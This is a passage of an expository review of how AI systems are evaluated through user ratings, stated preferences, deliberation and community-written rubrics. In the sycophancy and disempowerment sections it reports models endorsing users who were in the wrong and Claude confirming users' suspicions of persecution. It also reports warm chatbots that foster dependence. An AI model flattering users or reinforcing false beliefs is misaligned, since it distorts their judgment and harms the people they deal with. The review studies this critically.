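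Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

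Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers vary) more than the recent tweets. They liked the political tweets it chose less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

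Ranking by stated preference had its own drawback, because it showed people fewer tweets from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets that each person said they valued most, the selection was less angry and less partisan, mainly for this reason. The selected tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards the other side. Each person's pool held only about twenty tweets, so a larger one might have included civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed.

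### Sycophantic advice

Milli and colleagues could compare what people did with what they said they wanted. But with sycophancy, people may sincerely prefer the answer that serves them worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by testing how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

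Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The model was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of their actions.

After the live chats, people who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

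The experiments had no neutral model. In the live chats, one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, and some people may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes provide better evidence of distorted judgment because the community had found the person to be in the wrong. The effects on people's sense of being right were also larger in those disputes, between 1.5 and 2 points.

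In these experiments, people gave higher ratings to a model that agreed with them, and the agreement changed what they intended to do. A developer who relied on the ratings would choose that model without learning about the change in intentions.

### Ratings of conversations that may mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in everyday use. The Anthropic-led project used Clio's methods to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely proves any of these, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for them.

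Claude classified the conversations and rated 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In one group of these, Claude had "confirmed" users' suspicions that relatives or governments were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

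The classifications are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written for them.

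People plausibly give poor ratings once they discover the harm, but this is partly true by definition, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret when deciding whether someone had acted against their values. People who write "I should have listened to my own intuition" are unlikely to press thumbs up. The higher ratings for the other conversations are more informative, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

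The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and serves as a reward in training. They used 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over people's judgments. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it. The model's scores therefore did not reflect users' apparent liking for such answers, but they didn't correct for it either.

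### Four weeks with a chatbot

Effects on people's lives may appear too slowly for a rating or a short A/B test to capture. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

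People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat. Someone going through a lonely month may chat more because of it, so the link doesn't show that chatting caused the loneliness. On average, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

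People spent the most time with the engaging voice, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. A company that judged the versions by session length would have picked it. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice were also less dependent than those with text. But that comparison is shaky because the voice affected how long people chatted, and adjusting for time can undo the benefit of random assignment.

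Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot's warmth more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal workings of an open model to make it more or less relationship-seeking (for example, joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user). Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

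After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings barely differed. Even so, people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They showed no benefit on tests of emotional and social health. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have overestimated how much people would keep liking the warmth.

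Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they consider a sign of dependency. That figure alone is weak evidence, because if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random, about a quarter of people would show this pattern. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more showed the pattern.

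### Who decides what is good for users?

A user might reply that none of this is the researchers' business, because adults choose their own friends, films and advisers, and a developer who overrides their ratings for their own good is being paternalistic. The people who wanted GPT-4o back knew what they liked about it. Researchers also bring their own values, such as the belief that people should usually apologise after a quarrel.

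Sharma and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that an AI also risks disempowering users if it replaces their value judgments with its own, even if the intent is good. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer.

But someone who presses thumbs up approves of only one answer. They haven't agreed that the model should flatter them, or everyone else, more in future. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the endorsing model "objective" or "honest", so they may not have known what they were approving. Telling users that a model tends to agree with them, and letting them choose a more critical one, would respect their judgment better than following every rating or ignoring all ratings.

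The objection is also weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the user. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, his five-star rating doesn't measure how the advice affected her.

### Asking again later

One way to avoid imposing an outsider's values is to compare a person's first opinion of an AI conversation with their later one. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to do this. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT where to go on holiday. BITE prompts her to rate the conversation on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. When a booking confirmation later arrives in her email, BITE prompts her to say whether the conversation influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently. She can also share her browsing history from the time in between.

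Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them. Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, and participants explained that they had checked other sources or looked at their options again. With eight participants, the study tests the method more than it establishes a finding. The p-value for trust was 0.045, but testing six independent qualities at the usual 5% threshold gives a 26% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it.

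Ratings can also rise over time. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that novelty can inflate early ratings, but cites a study of an AI tool that people found even more useful once they had learned to customise it. Users may not notice some effects. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists by Ehsan and colleagues, in which immediate improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise. Asking the doctors whether they were satisfied might not have revealed that loss, so an evaluator would also need to test them without the AI.

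In a long study, average ratings can rise simply because less satisfied users leave. Suppose half of an assistant's 100 users rate it 5 and half rate it 3, for an average of 4. If 25 of the users who rated it 3 quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 4.3, although nobody's opinion has changed. To measure long-term satisfaction, developers should therefore choose a random sample of users at the start and keep surveying them, including those who stop using the product.

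## Asking people to state preferences, weigh trade-offs and deliberate

Ratings and usage records show how people respond to existing products. If a shop has to choose between a faster agent and a more accurate one, and has built neither, it needs to ask its customers which they would prefer. Asking how much each quality matters is little help, because people tend to rate everything as important. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a survey in which 1,396 people rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Helpfulness, factuality and fluency all averaged between 87 and 90 out of 100.

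### Paying with time

Health economists get more informative answers by asking people what they would give up. In the time trade-off, a method from the early 1970s, an interviewer describes a health state, such as constant back pain, and asks whether the person would prefer ten years in that state or a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven years, the person values the state at 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health.

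Economists can then compare treatments that do different things. Raising a patient's health from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years counts the same as two extra years of full health (10 × 0.2 = 2). This method assumes that people's willingness to give up years depends only on their health. A mother who refuses to give up any of the next ten years because she wants to see her children grow up would rate life with back pain at 1.0, the same as full health, however much it hurt.

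Surveys can also measure trade-offs about AI in waiting time. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) describes a survey that asked 987 Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The program would take one to six weeks less than the usual eight, but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. Among people answering from their own point of view, the standardised effect of speed was 0.19 and that of errors 0.40. Each had six evenly spaced levels, a week apart for speed and five points apart for errors, so one week less waiting made up for about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections (5 × 0.19/0.40).

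Welfare claimants, about a fifth of the sample, were more averse to the AI than other people in all 36 combinations of speed and error. A welfare office that adopted the sample's average trade-off between speed and error would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't claim welfare.

### What privacy is worth in a choice experiment

A discrete choice experiment can handle several qualities at once. Researchers describe products by a few attributes, vary them, and ask people to choose between the resulting profiles. Suppose the choice is between two assistants:

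| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 84% |
| Waiting time | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Staff may read chats | Yes | No |

Each person makes several such choices, and the researchers fit a logit model to them. It gives each profile a value V and assumes that people usually, but not always, pick the higher one:

V = 0.10 × accuracy − 0.02 × seconds − 0.60 (if staff may read chats)

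chance of choosing B = e^V(B) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

With these invented coefficients, A is worth 9.0 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 8.2 and B is worth 8.4 − 0.1 = 8.3, so about 52% of choices should go to B. The ratios of the coefficients are easier to interpret. Keeping staff out of the chats is worth 0.60/0.10 = 6 percentage points of accuracy, or 0.60/0.02 = 30 seconds of waiting. If people answer carelessly, all the coefficients shrink, but the ratios should stay about the same.

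Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to make six choices between two subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. Dividing each feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gave its value in dollars. People would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to stop the company training models on their chats. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human reviewers.

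Nobody had to pay, though, and only 18% of these users had ever bought a plan for its better privacy. Zou also left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the values may be too high for people who wouldn't subscribe. The order of the three features is more trustworthy than the amounts, because all three values come from dividing by the same price coefficient. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) argues that choice experiments are more reliable than other ways of asking for preferences because they resemble real decisions between products. That is plausible for the order of the features, but less so for how much people would spend.

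Choice experiments about AI have been most common in medicine. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 of them and found that effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 applications they covered. The experiments often included the way a system presents its results, but this mattered least in nine applications. Where a service is free, researchers can measure trade-offs in waiting time instead of money, as in the Australian experiment *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*.

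Such rankings depend on the range of levels that people see. Researchers usually calculate an attribute's importance by taking the difference in value between its best and worst levels and dividing it by the sum of these differences for all attributes. In the invented example, suppose accuracy varies from 80% to 95%, waiting time varies from 5 to 15 seconds, and privacy is either yes or no. The differences are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6, so accuracy accounts for 65% of the total. If the researchers vary accuracy only from 88% to 90%, its share falls to 20%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

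The model also assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any loss. Some people wouldn't let staff read their chats for any benefit, but the fitted coefficient averages their preferences with those of people who don't mind.

### Letting a model choose the questions

A choice experiment covers only the attributes its designers thought of. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li and colleagues proposed having a language model interview the user and choose its own questions. The model can ask about things the user might not think to include in a prompt. For example, if someone who wants a news filter says "no sport", the model could ask whether that includes the Olympics, and then whether it includes a doping scandal.

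The best question is one whose answer the system can't predict. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to eight profiles of the user. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly gives one bit of information, so three such questions can identify the right profile if the user answers reliably. A question that separates one profile from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits on average. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) uses a calculation of this kind to select the question and a language model to word it.

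Li and colleagues found that people considered answering a model's questions less work than writing a prompt, and that the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. This helps a user who had forgotten something. But if the user had no view until the model asked, the interview may have helped create the preference it recorded.

People seem to like being asked about their preferences. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people rated ways of tailoring an AI to its user. Methods that relied on users' explicit answers scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that inferred preferences from data such as chat history or demographics scored 53.

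### PRISM and the datasets that followed

Those 530 people had first contributed to PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and other colleagues collected in late 2023 and published in 2024. Unusually, it links what people said they wanted with how they rated actual answers. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described how an AI should behave and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, they typed a request, rated answers from up to four models, and continued with the one they liked best. The models are long out of date and were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words, so the ratings are a poor guide to current systems.

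*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted people's written wishes for AI by the values they expressed. Truthfulness came up in 49%, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. But some people used truthfulness to mean claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others a willingness to voice unpopular views. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human and how strict its safety rules should be. The percentages are approximate, because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, apparently Krippendorff's alpha).

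When Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants what they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Over those two years, the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But people may find it easy to agree with their own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, at 121 characters on average, but the original statements averaged only about 40 words, so the average edit was about half as long as a statement.

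They also trained a personal version of a model on each person's earlier ratings, and had participants compare it with three others without knowing which was which. People picked the personal version's first answer 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on everyone's ratings and 22.0% for the original model. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what people in general prefer, and part of that came from longer and more sycophantic answers.

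Chen and colleagues used the original PRISM data to test whether people give higher ratings to answers with the qualities they call important, such as factuality. On average, people gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on the qualities they cared about. But this link disappeared when the researchers measured the qualities from the text itself. For factuality, they counted numerals and capitalised words, and this count was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer. The link is therefore more likely to have disappeared because the text measures were poor than because people don't know what they value.

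Answer length was more strongly linked to ratings than any other feature measured, but the survey had never asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight. So a specific complaint can be more useful to a developer than a high score for "helpful".

PRISM's participants could rate only the answers that the models wrote, and those answers were much alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India hand-picked answers that expressed different values. For example, one grieving person might prefer an answer that mentions faith, and another might prefer a secular one. The researchers then gave 21 models the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These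 values matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Some of the variation between people must be chance. Each person made only about 14 choices on the two main dimensions, and people who clicked at random would also have been scattered around the middle. This doesn't affect the finding about the models. When a model wrote four separate answers to a request, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. When the researchers told it to write four answers representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

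### When the question changes the answer

All these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment that casts doubt on this. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in a pair might give a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

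Preference reversal occurs when someone chooses the safer of two bets but asks a higher price to sell the riskier one. Someone who values the safer bet more should both choose it and ask more for it. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the prizes, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the original experiment and repeated it in 1979 with real money and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences when asked for them.

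People are inconsistent about AI too. PRISM-X's participants ranked four models and rated each one out of 100, one task straight after the other. Their top-ranked model was also their highest-rated in only 69% of cases. Some of the mismatches will have been near-ties or slips, but a developer who used only one of the two questions would sometimes have picked a different model for the same person, depending on which question they used.

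*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to everyday use. If people form their preferences partly by talking to an AI, a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want, and a measure of satisfaction wouldn't show whether it had done so.

Preferences can change with how a question is asked without being arbitrary. Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals between bets of nearly equal value, but hardly anyone would reverse a preference between winning $4 and winning $400. An evaluator can ask the same question in two ways, for instance as a choice and as a price, and rely only on preferences that appear both times.

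### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raises a deeper objection, that even stable preferences are the wrong thing to build AI around. It criticises the view that an AI should satisfy the preferences of the person it serves as far as possible, or their combined preferences if it serves many people.

They argue that preferences leave out reasons. If the shop's agent has a record that a customer prefers short answers but not the reason, it has no basis for deciding when to make an exception. They also argue that people can't always rank options on a single scale, such as when weighing honesty against kindness. A logit model will still produce a rate of exchange between the two.

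Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI to standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. In the kettle case, the customer might want $100 back for a $60 kettle, and the shop might want to pay nothing. Averaging the two gives $50, which is unfair to the customer. A good shop assistant would refund the $60 she is owed.

Supporters of preference methods can reply that somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and that without evidence of what people want, the developer will probably decide. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to ask people for more than a choice, rather than to stop asking them. Several projects have tried this by collecting people's reasons or having them discuss the question with others.

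### Values cards and moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a method called moral graph elicitation with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. OpenAI supported the work.

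If a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then listed those things on a short "values card" that the participant could edit. For example, "Abortion is murder" might lead to a card about helping someone find people with more life experience to talk to.

Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

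Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. If 40 people judge value A wiser than B and ten judge D wiser than A, a simple count of votes puts A first, but PageRank passes A's support on to D. The aim is to let uncommon experience influence the ranking. "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often among people who had considered an abortion, rose towards the top under PageRank as more people took part, while it slipped slightly in a simple count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one topic.

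Afterwards, 89% of participants agreed that their own value had ended up in a fair position. But the arrows may not represent participants' own judgments. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The researchers could have tested this by showing some participants a story in which the person moved the other way.

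Participants were also about as likely to endorse values that came from a different request (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but the cards might be so general that they fit almost anything. When they published, they had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody knew whether users would like a model trained on it.

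### A constitution written by the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) went as far as training a model on principles that 1,002 American adults supplied. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which an AI judges a model's answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and the model learns from those judgments. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who weren't familiar with generative AI.

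Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements but don't reply to them. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and off-topic, offensive or unclear statements, which left 275. They also removed some statements asking for behavior they thought training couldn't produce, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Excluding that demand would be harder to justify today because some AI agents can send emails.

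Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the product of the shares who agreed in each group:

score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

If 95% of one group agrees with a statement and 40% of the other does, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. In a simple vote, it would win 77% support if the first group were twice as large as the second. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. Since neither share can exceed 1, at least about 72% of each group agreed with every statement they kept.

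*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller of the two groups, but it gives much less protection to a minority whose members are spread across both, such as people who use screen readers, because the software groups people by how they vote. If 5% of each group reject a principle that everyone else accepts, the principle still scores 0.90.

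Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. On contentious topics, it more often reframed the matter positively instead of refusing to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles. So although the public clearly affected the constitution's text, its influence on the model's behaviour is harder to establish.

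According to its model card for Claude 3, Anthropic took a principle about respect for disability rights from the public's constitution and added it to Claude's constitution in 2024.

### Deliberative polls

People can vote on Polis without having to hear why others disagree with them. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Everyone then answers the questionnaire again. People form opinions while answering, and the method is designed to give them good conditions for doing so.

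A control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't take part in the discussions. Suppose support for letting AI agents make payments rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 41% to 45% in the control group. The news or the repeated questions could explain 4 percentage points of the participants' rise, leaving 11 to attribute to the deliberation.

Meta has used this method to ask the public about AI. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues' *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) reports on its first poll about AI, which had 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 people in control groups. According to Democracy Technologies, participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. A second poll asked nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how proactive and human-like AI agents should be (Stanford Deliberative Democracy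 Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a poll of 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants welcomed agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to be told when they were dealing with an agent.

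These answers are more useful to a designer than a yes or no to "Do you trust AI agents?", because they specify conditions. The shop could let its agent prepare a refund and have the customer approve the amount. However, Meta's summary doesn't name any product the company changed as a result. The companies could also ignore any finding they disliked, whereas a government can write a poll's conclusions into law. In October 2025 the same Stanford lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI act.

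Participants' views after a weekend of briefings may also differ from those of the product's users. A customer who has never heard the arguments for an approval step may see it only as an annoyance. A company that adopts the participants' advice still has to test it on ordinary users and explain to them why the step is there.

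## Evaluation with communities and people subject to AI decisions

The companies that paid for deliberative polls chose the topics and decided what to do with the answers. Some researchers go further and have people help write the standard evaluators use to judge a system. These people may know something its developers don't, such as how a blind person uses a cane. They may also be people who never chose the system but are subject to its decisions.

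### Thick evaluation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between thin and thick description to AI-generated pictures. A thin description of a wink records that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains that she was sharing a joke with a friend. Similarly, a thin evaluation might compare a picture of a Sri Lankan street with reference photographs, while in a thick evaluation, Sri Lankans discuss what the picture conveys about them.

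Qadri and colleagues held workshops with 37 people, 11 each in Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 in India. Beforehand, each participant wrote requests that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the resulting pictures alone, then met in groups for about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good representation", because they wanted to learn what participants would mean by it. Participants found five kinds of fault:

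| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A particular object looks wrong | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Something typical is absent | An island country has no beaches |
| Lack of specificity | Details belong to another group | Saris suggest northern India in general |
| Incoherence | The parts don't belong together | People go boating at a Sikh temple |
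| Connotation | The picture suggests something unwelcome | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

Only the first fault is easy to check against a photograph. Even if a model drew the temple, the water and the boats perfectly, a Sikh would know that nobody goes boating there.

Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One Pakistani participant thought pictures of women should show traditional dress because only a small minority dress otherwise. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman. A participant from Kashmir objected to models that add hijabs for diversity, since Muslims are the majority there and she also wanted to see women without hijabs. A single rule about diversity would therefore fail in some places.

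Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluation to complement thin tests, which are easier to repeat. Some participants couldn't explain what was wrong with a picture beyond saying "there's a vibe". That judgment may be sound, but a developer can't apply it to thousands of pictures or use it to compare this year's model with last year's.

### From a workshop to a rubric

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to put such knowledge into rubrics, which are written lists of scoring criteria, that an AI judge could use. They involved communities in defining vague concepts, the stage at which Wallach and colleagues had recommended involving them.

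Researchers held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities helped choose two objects for each group to discuss. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille by touch. The Tamil Nadu group discussed a board game and a drum, and the Kerala group discussed a sari and a racing boat.

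For the guide cane, participants considered ten images, some AI-generated and some real photographs, with descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They said whether each image could represent a guide cane to the general public, and why. They often complained that a picture looked like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. Then they listed what mattered most in a good picture.

The researchers separated the visible features that participants had mentioned from their reasons. They left out features that participants disagreed about, such as red reflective tape, and turned the most important of the others into yes-or-no criteria:

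| Reason | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A blind person must be able to use it | It isn't deformed; the handle isn't curved; it is a long stick (about five feet); parts of it are white; it has a tip at the bottom |
| It shouldn't look like something else | It isn't a wooden walking stick; it has no candy-cane stripes |

An image passes only if it meets all seven criteria. A white cane with a tip and a curved handle meets six and fails.

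Johnson and colleagues then had five image models draw each object, producing 50 images per object, and a researcher scored them by hand. Forty percent of the guide canes passed, but none of the racing boats did. The rubrics also showed what had gone wrong. OpenAI's GPT Image-1 mostly failed on the drum because it added decorative patterns, while every drum from the other models lacked the black disc on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. This is more useful to a developer than a low average rating. Newer image models may well do better, but the criteria will still apply to them.

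When a researcher applied the rubrics to the images from the workshops, the results matched the majority of participants for more than 80% of images. The rubrics drew on those same participants' judgments, so this match is weaker support than it seems. Participants also disagreed on a third of the images, so no rubric could have matched everyone.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the sari was much like the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which doesn't help someone who can't see it, and its rubric for the drum left out the black disc.

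A newer model might get these facts right, but it still couldn't determine what a community wants. For example, real notetaker devices have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants preferred pictures with the braille keyboard because it emphasises touch and suits their campaign for public investment in accessible technology.

### How well an AI judge applied the rubrics

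GPT-4o also scored all 300 images with the communities' rubrics. The last column below follows from the first and gives the agreement that a judge would have reached by rejecting every image:

| Object | Passed by researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Board game | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
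| Drum | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Sari | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Racing boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher ranged from 78% to 88%, but only for the guide cane was it higher than that of a judge that rejected everything. Such a judge would be useless, so high agreement means as little here as it did for Guven and colleagues' coders. Even for the guide cane, GPT-4o passed about five images that the researcher failed and failed about three that the researcher passed. These errors partly cancelled out, so its pass rate of 44% was close to the researcher's 40%.

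GPT-4o judged colour well but struggled with shape. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed a valid pattern and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it applied badly were highly important to participants.

Johnson and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge without modifying it, and didn't reword the criteria it applied poorly. A newer model would probably do better, but evaluators would still need to check it on each criterion separately. Otherwise a community could write a good rubric and get scores that reflect only half of it.

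### Students who reported on their own chats

A community can also judge a system against what its members were trying to do with it. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension for this purpose. After using ChatGPT, the user describes the conversation, says what it was for and how it went, rates it from 1 to 5, and adds a link to the full conversation. Another community could change the questions or use the tool with a different chatbot.

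In a two-week pilot, 26 students at an American university submitted 206 reports, of which Ojewale and colleagues could analyse 194. The average rating was 4.19, yet the students hadn't achieved their goal in 45 conversations (23%). One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, which the rating alone would not have shown.

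Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of single-exchange conversations. A developer could misread these longer conversations as a sign of interest, just as the Microsoft team mistook long sessions for success. In the most common failure, ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant.

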